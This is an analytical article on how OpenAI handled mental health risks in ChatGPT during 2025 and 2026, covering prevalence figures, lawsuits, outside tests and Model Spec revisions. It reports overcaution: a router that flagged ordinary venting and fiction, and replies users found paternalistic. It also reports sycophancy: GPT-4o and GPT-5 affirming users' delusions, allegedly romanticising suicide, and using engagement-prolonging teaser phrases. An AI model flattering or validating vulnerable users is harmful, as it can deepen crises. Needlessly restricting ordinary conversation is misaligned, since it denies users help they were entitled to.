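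| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and adding them up would overstate the total. WIRED first combined the last two groups, then corrected its story. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on psychosis associated with AI, adds that nobody outside OpenAI has validated the figures, and that they don't separate psychosis from delusions linked to the chatbot.

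The true numbers could be lower. OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that it misses fewer real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a detector catches every case but also flags one in 1,000 people who don't have it. Among a million users, it will flag 100 people who have the condition and about 1,000 who don't. OpenAI has not published its detector's error rates. It told WIRED only that it can take a person's chat history into account. For example, a sudden claim to a Nobel-worthy discovery counts for more if the user has never discussed science before.

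The true figures could also be higher, but the gap between OpenAI's 0.07% and surveys of mental illness doesn't show that its detector is bad. *Prevalence of Mental Disorders in the WHO Eastern Mediterranean Region*, which pools studies from that region, puts psychosis at 0.5% of people, about seven times OpenAI's figure, even without counting mania. But many people with a psychotic disorder are stable or in treatment and have no reason to show symptoms in an everyday conversation. OpenAI was counting apparent emergencies in a single week, so even a good detector might produce a gap of roughly this size.

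The same comparison for suicide is even less conclusive, because surveys usually ask about a whole year. The World Health Organization surveys cited in *Suicidal ideation and behavior in youth in low- and middle-income countries* found that about 2% of people had suicidal thoughts within 12 months. Recent German research, cited in *Suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among adults in Germany*, found a combined rate of 5.1% for suicidal thoughts and behaviours.

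If each of those people had been suicidal in only one week of the year, the weekly share would be between 0.04% and 0.1%, which is below OpenAI's 0.15%. If their thoughts had lasted all year, it would be 2% to 5%. The true share is presumably in between, and OpenAI counted only people who typed something explicit about planning or intent. Its figure is therefore a plausible estimate of how many people disclose this to ChatGPT, but probably far lower than the number of users who are suicidal.

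In a New York Times investigation excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, mental health professionals said OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Most of those people will never have a crisis, so this range doesn't contradict the 0.07%. But it suggests that a constantly validating chatbot could harm many people who would not yet appear in OpenAI's count. The experts also agreed that GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor.

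### "Prove it"

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who had criticised the April release, responded in The New York Times one day after the figures came out. He mainly challenged Altman's 14 October claim that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could soon allow erotica. Tangermann quotes his demand, "Prove it," in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. Adler called the prevalence figures a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had published no rates from earlier months for comparison.

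His experience at OpenAI gave him a reason to connect erotica with mental health. In 2021 he led the company's product safety team, which found that a customer's role-playing game was producing violent sexual stories, some involving children. He recalls in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a syndicated version of the essay, that OpenAI then banned erotic uses, largely because users' emotional attachments were so intense and the company lacked the tools to manage them safely. He now wants regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, similar to the safety data that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish.

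OpenAI published a before-and-after comparison of the model's replies, but not the same comparison for users. A trend in prevalence would be difficult to interpret, since the user base keeps growing and OpenAI warns that changes in its methods may make later figures incomparable. OpenAI could avoid much of this difficulty by running one fixed detector on samples from different months. Without such data, the figures support the claim that the replies improved, but not Altman's broader claim about the problem itself.

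Adler had earlier warned that AI companies tend to publish material that reflects well on them. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu set this remark beside OpenAI's headline figure of 65% to 80%. The warning fits this case only partly, because OpenAI also volunteered unflattering figures. It disclosed that more than a million people a week may be discussing suicide plans with its product, and that its August model had failed 73% of a test on delusions and mania. However, the August model's very low score makes the new score look better.

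WIRED noted that even if clinicians prefer the new replies, nobody knows whether those replies lead people in crisis to seek help sooner. More of the same data would not answer that question. Heidecke said only that he hoped they would. OpenAI could study this, since it had already surveyed thousands of users for its March study of emotional use.

### Reactions from clinicians and other experts

Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at the University of California, San Francisco, told the BBC that 0.07% of hundreds of millions "can be quite a few people". He also said that AI can widen access to mental health support, within limits. In the same report, republished by MyJoyOnline, the law professor Robin Feldman credited OpenAI for sharing the statistics but warned that a person at risk may be unable to heed warnings on a screen. That objection applies well to hotline numbers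 and break reminders, but less to the model's refusal to confirm a delusion, because the refusal doesn't depend on the user following advice.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard has seen a sharp rise in cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions and wants more research and clear guidelines. OpenAI was still unsure how best to respond to a crisis. Heidecke told Platformer that the company was exploring ways to let users reach an emergency contact or a hotline by pressing a button.

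Platformer's columnist also criticised OpenAI's sample reply to the user who prefers AI to people. The reply ends by asking what makes conversations with the model "feel easier or better than talking to people", which the columnist saw as fishing for a compliment and prolonging the conversation that worried OpenAI. But a therapist might well ask something similar to learn what the user finds hard about other people. Which reading is right depends on what the model does with the answer, which the published example doesn't show.

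### Users who found the model cold

Many users complained of the opposite problem. In November OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1, the next version of the model, and received more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. The Decoder reports that people felt the newer models were cold, like a therapist trying too hard to keep a distance. They were angriest about the router, which could activate when users vented about work or described fictional violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Some neurodivergent users, who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, said its caution made it harder to use, and one accused OpenAI of discriminating against them. OpenAI replied that it had "a lot of feedback to work on".

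These were unusually engaged users, and The Decoder cautions that most people never choose a model. The complaints also predate the October update. *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small ethnography from Heidelberg University, found that users described the original GPT-5, released in August, as condescending and paternalistic. The effect of the new safety training is therefore hard to separate from the effects of the router and the loss of GPT-4o's warmth.

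The complaints about false alarms are to be expected, because even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms when the events it looks for are rare. OpenAI may reasonably accept them to avoid missing a suicidal user. But it published no figure for how many healthy users it reroutes or redirects to a crisis line, so neither the company nor its critics could show whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

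## Tests, lawsuits and further revisions, November 2025 to December 2026

Outside tests after the revision found that ChatGPT could still affirm delusions. In one, researchers from King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK worked with The Guardian and posed as patients to the free version of ChatGPT-5. Their characters, some taken from role-play cases in training textbooks, included a suicidal teenager, a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder and someone with symptoms of psychosis. Macao News (2025) reports that the chatbot responded well to milder conditions but missed risky behaviour and did not challenge delusional beliefs in serious cases. *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident register, also describes the chatbot as affirming delusions and encouraging dangerous behaviour.

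Under the Model Spec, affirming a delusion that could distress the user is a more serious failure than not challenging it, because affirming it breaks a root-level rule. Failing to challenge the delusion may not break such a rule, since OpenAI's approved replies about the newscasters never tell the user that the belief is false. The psychologists seem to have wanted more than OpenAI asks of its models.

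A test with a handful of characters can show that a failure happens, but not how often. The name "ChatGPT-5" also applies to both the August and October versions, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the improvement OpenAI reported.

### Longer conversations and simulated users

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested models in long conversations, where OpenAI had admitted its safeguards were weaker. The researchers wrote 30 messages, one per simulated day, from a stressed, isolated man who sleeps too little. He begins with mildly odd experiences, then grows suspicious of technology and finally develops psychotic ideas. In November and December 2025, the researchers sent the messages in the same order to 15 models, including GPT-4o and both versions of GPT-5.1, the successor to the October GPT-5.

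Researchers sorted the models' behaviour over the month into four trajectories, so a single reply is a poor guide to how a model will behave later. On the last day, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering. OpenAI's clause about never quitting rules that out by default for its own models.

The fixed script makes the models easy to compare, but the man never reacts to what they tell him, so the test cannot show whether a reply would calm him or make him worse. The researchers also collected only one reply per model per day, so it is unclear how much a second run would differ.

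In *AI Psychosis* (2026), a language model simulates a user by imitating a real Reddit user's style and reacting to a chatbot's replies. The researchers score each of the simulated user's messages for delusion-related language. In one paraphrased conversation about a figure called Mira, GPT-5 writes that the user's account "truly sounds like memory rather than fantasy". Several messages later, it calls the experience "deeply, unmistakably real".

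If such a belief might lead to distress, these replies break the October rule, although each would look fairly harmless on its own. This is one selected example, and the researchers ran the model with their own short instructions and without ChatGPT's router. It shows that GPT-5 can reply this way, but not how often ChatGPT does.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure:

- In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), an automated grader checks whether a reply validates a delusion, but also whether it labels the user's beliefs as symptoms of a mental health condition. OpenAI's approved reply to the frightened newscaster user, which mentions a possible symptom of stress, comes close to failing the second check.
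- In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), the definition of delusional content includes intense emotional attachment to the AI. The October Model Spec treats attachment separately and accepts it if the rest of the user's life doesn't suffer.

A model could therefore follow OpenAI's rules closely and still do badly on someone else's test.

According to *DelusionEval* (2026), none of the earlier tests it reviews used real conversations between users and chatbots. Two of those tests, one by Yeung and colleagues and one by Paech, found that many or all of the models tested confirmed or reinforced delusions, but both predate the October update. Only OpenAI can study its users' conversations at scale, and it has an interest in the result.

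The tests also mostly cover models that ChatGPT users can no longer choose. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, five months before *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* appeared, and ChatGPT now runs on GPT-6.

### OpenAI's later scores

In October 2025, OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. Scores from these tests are comparable over time only if the conversations and the grader stay the same. For its October figures, OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly. If it keeps doing this, each new test will be harder than the last, and a lower score may not mean a worse model.

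OpenAI has also measured compliance with the whole Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) reported results for six models on 596 short test conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
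| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The gap between GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models is too large to be due to chance. The differences within the GPT-5 family are less certain, because with 596 conversations, sampling error alone could produce a two-point gap like the one between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, which may have helped it get the top score.

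This test provides only weak evidence about the October rules. Guo and Wolfe divide the Model Spec into 225 focus areas, with fewer than three conversations for each on average. They used simple, everyday situations and plan to add longer and adversarial conversations. They also give a minor breach of style the same weight as encouraging a delusion. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously.

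### The lawsuits

On 6 November 2025, ten days after the revision, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI in California state courts. Four concern people who died by suicide in the summer of 2025, including a 17-year-old. In the other three, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT drew them into delusions or a breakdown. The lawyers blame GPT-4o in all seven suits and say OpenAI released it too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

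In December, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman also sued. Her son had killed her and himself in August, and the estate alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her.

These harms all came before the revision and the October model update. They are relevant to whether OpenAI should have written such rules, and trained its models to follow them, much earlier, but they can't show that the new rules failed.

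A January 2026 suit is a partial exception, concerning a 40-year-old Colorado man who died within about a week of the revision. His mother alleges that GPT-4o romanticised death and turned a favourite children's book into a "suicide lullaby". Paying subscribers could still choose GPT-4o at the time, and the October update had improved GPT-5, a different model. But OpenAI had been routing conversations with signs of acute distress away from older models since September. If the allegations are true, either the router failed to detect the signs or the model that took over did not help enough.

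OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in late November 2025. It denied causing the teenager's death and attributed it partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, since its terms required parental consent for minors and prohibited use for self-harm. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

Urging help does not answer the allegation about the suicide note, because it was only part of the February 2025 rule. The number of times the system urged help could even count against OpenAI, because it suggests the system had detected the danger repeatedly and carried on.

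California law generally bars plaintiffs from citing later safety measures to prove negligence, so they may find it hard to use the October revision as evidence. But the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that this bar does not cover strict product liability, which the Raine family also claims.

At the start of 2026, no court had decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. Readers would have to check the court records for later developments.

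### Rules for teenagers

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI updated the Model Spec with principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encouraging offline relationships, being open about what to expect, and treating teenagers neither as children nor as adults. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

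The new principles for teenagers are firmer than the adult rules in some places where the October text was vague. The model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with teenagers and should not help them hide harm. When there is a credible risk, it should encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult. The Raine family alleges that ChatGPT kept their son from reaching out.

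OpenAI has to know who is a teenager to apply these rules. It was beginning to introduce a system that predicts users' ages and treats them as under 18 when it is unsure, unless they verify that they are adults. This is probably the safer default, but it gives some adults the teenage version, which will annoy those who already found ChatGPT paternalistic.

In August 2026, OpenAI clarified in the Model Spec which "relational interactions" are appropriate for teenagers and how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. The second change could affect how the model responds to delusions, since a user who asks why newscasters are targeting them is relying on an unsupported premise. OpenAI's short release note doesn't make this connection.

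### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after user protests forced it to bring the model back. Only 0.1% of users still chose it every day, according to the company's figures in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). That would be about 800,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users Altman had cited in October. Many users objected again, partly because they found the newer model cold. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* describes people who felt they had formed friendships and emotional bonds with GPT-4o, which some called the "love model".

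For those users, the retirement caused the kind of loss that makes emotional reliance dangerous, but keeping the model would have prolonged their reliance. The October rules don't help with this choice because they cover what a model writes, not when OpenAI may withdraw it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o only from ChatGPT and left developers' access unchanged at the time, so a companion app could keep using the model, which was the least compliant in Guo and Wolfe's test.

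OpenAI kept adjusting the tone of its newer models. It made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 and "more measured and grounded" in February. In March, it reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, then reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Those phrases encourage users to keep talking, which fits badly with OpenAI's position that its models shouldn't seek "non-beneficial time-on-site".

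### Safety summaries

A model with access only to the current conversation can miss danger that builds up over several. In the October sample about the rope, the danger is detectable because the user mentions the lost job and the rent in the same message. If they had described their despair on Monday and asked about rope in a new chat on Thursday, the second request would have looked ordinary.

OpenAI addressed this in May 2026 with safety summaries, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). These are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long to take it into account. OpenAI also trained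 ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up within one conversation.

| OpenAI's internal test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% better | 16% better |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% better | 52% better |

The percentages refer to how often the model gave the intended safe response, and they imply low starting rates. If a rate grew by half, it was at most 67% before, because it can't exceed 100%. If OpenAI means a rise of 50 percentage points, it was at most 50%. The starting rate could have been high only if OpenAI means that failures fell by half.

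These results don't contradict OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of over 95% reliability in long conversations, because the chart for that estimate covered only requests for self-harm instructions. ChatGPT could evidently handle those requests reliably and still miss danger that emerged gradually.

The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a healthy user as suicidal in later chats. In ordinary conversations, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how often the notes are wrong about a particular person.

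The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, not delusions, mania or emotional reliance, which OpenAI had added to the Model Spec seven months earlier. The omission is strange because attachment and delusions often grow over weeks and are hard to see in a single chat. OpenAI names biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, but none of these mental health subjects. One reason may be that a lasting record of someone's beliefs or affections would be more intrusive than a brief note about a suicide risk.

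### The rewrite of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" and drops most of the detailed rules on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority basically unchanged.

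OpenAI's announcement, its release note and the published comparisons do not show whether "Respect real-world ties" and the rules on delusions and mania survived, or at what rank. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) traces several other moves. For example, OpenAI placed the teenage principles under harm minimisation and lowered the rule on side effects from root to user level. It would be surprising if OpenAI had announced that demotion but not a weakening of its rules on psychosis, though its silence is not good evidence that those rules stayed the same.

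The greatest uncertainty is about real-world ties. According to 日本時事新聞, a new principle under human agency is that GPT should encourage contact with the people around the user, as far as this fits the user's goals, and should not become a substitute for relationships. This closely resembles the first requirement of the October 2025 section. But Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the new guidance on agency as a set of defaults, which users or developers can override.

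Users have lost no protection if the new principle stands beside the old section. If it replaced the section, a companion app could switch the protection off, and so could a user who wanted only the chatbot's company. The condition about the user's goals would make this easier, since a person who has given up on friends may no longer have the goal of seeing them.

After the August version, OpenAI removed the style guidance, including a rule to be warm, and left tone largely to users' preferences. Users who like an affectionate chatbot may therefore get one, which makes the limit on emotional closeness more important than before. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI also removed another of these rules, "love humanity", and argues that it was never just a matter of style.

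The new text also gives a fuller answer to the problem in the Iceland sample, where a user's request conflicts with what they might want after some sleep. OpenAI tells GPT to consider how users might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had time to think, and to raise these points when appropriate. But GPT must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. For a user who may be manic, this would support suggesting rest before the trip more than silently withholding the flights. If the root-level rule on mania is still in place, it would take priority.

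Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The sample on mania already had this weakness in 2025.

Eighteen months after the sycophantic GPT-4o, OpenAI was still training its models not to flatter people. On the day of the rewrite, it also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make it more concise and less likely to flatter users, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The update went to signed-out users and those on the free and cheapest plans, but didn't change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers.
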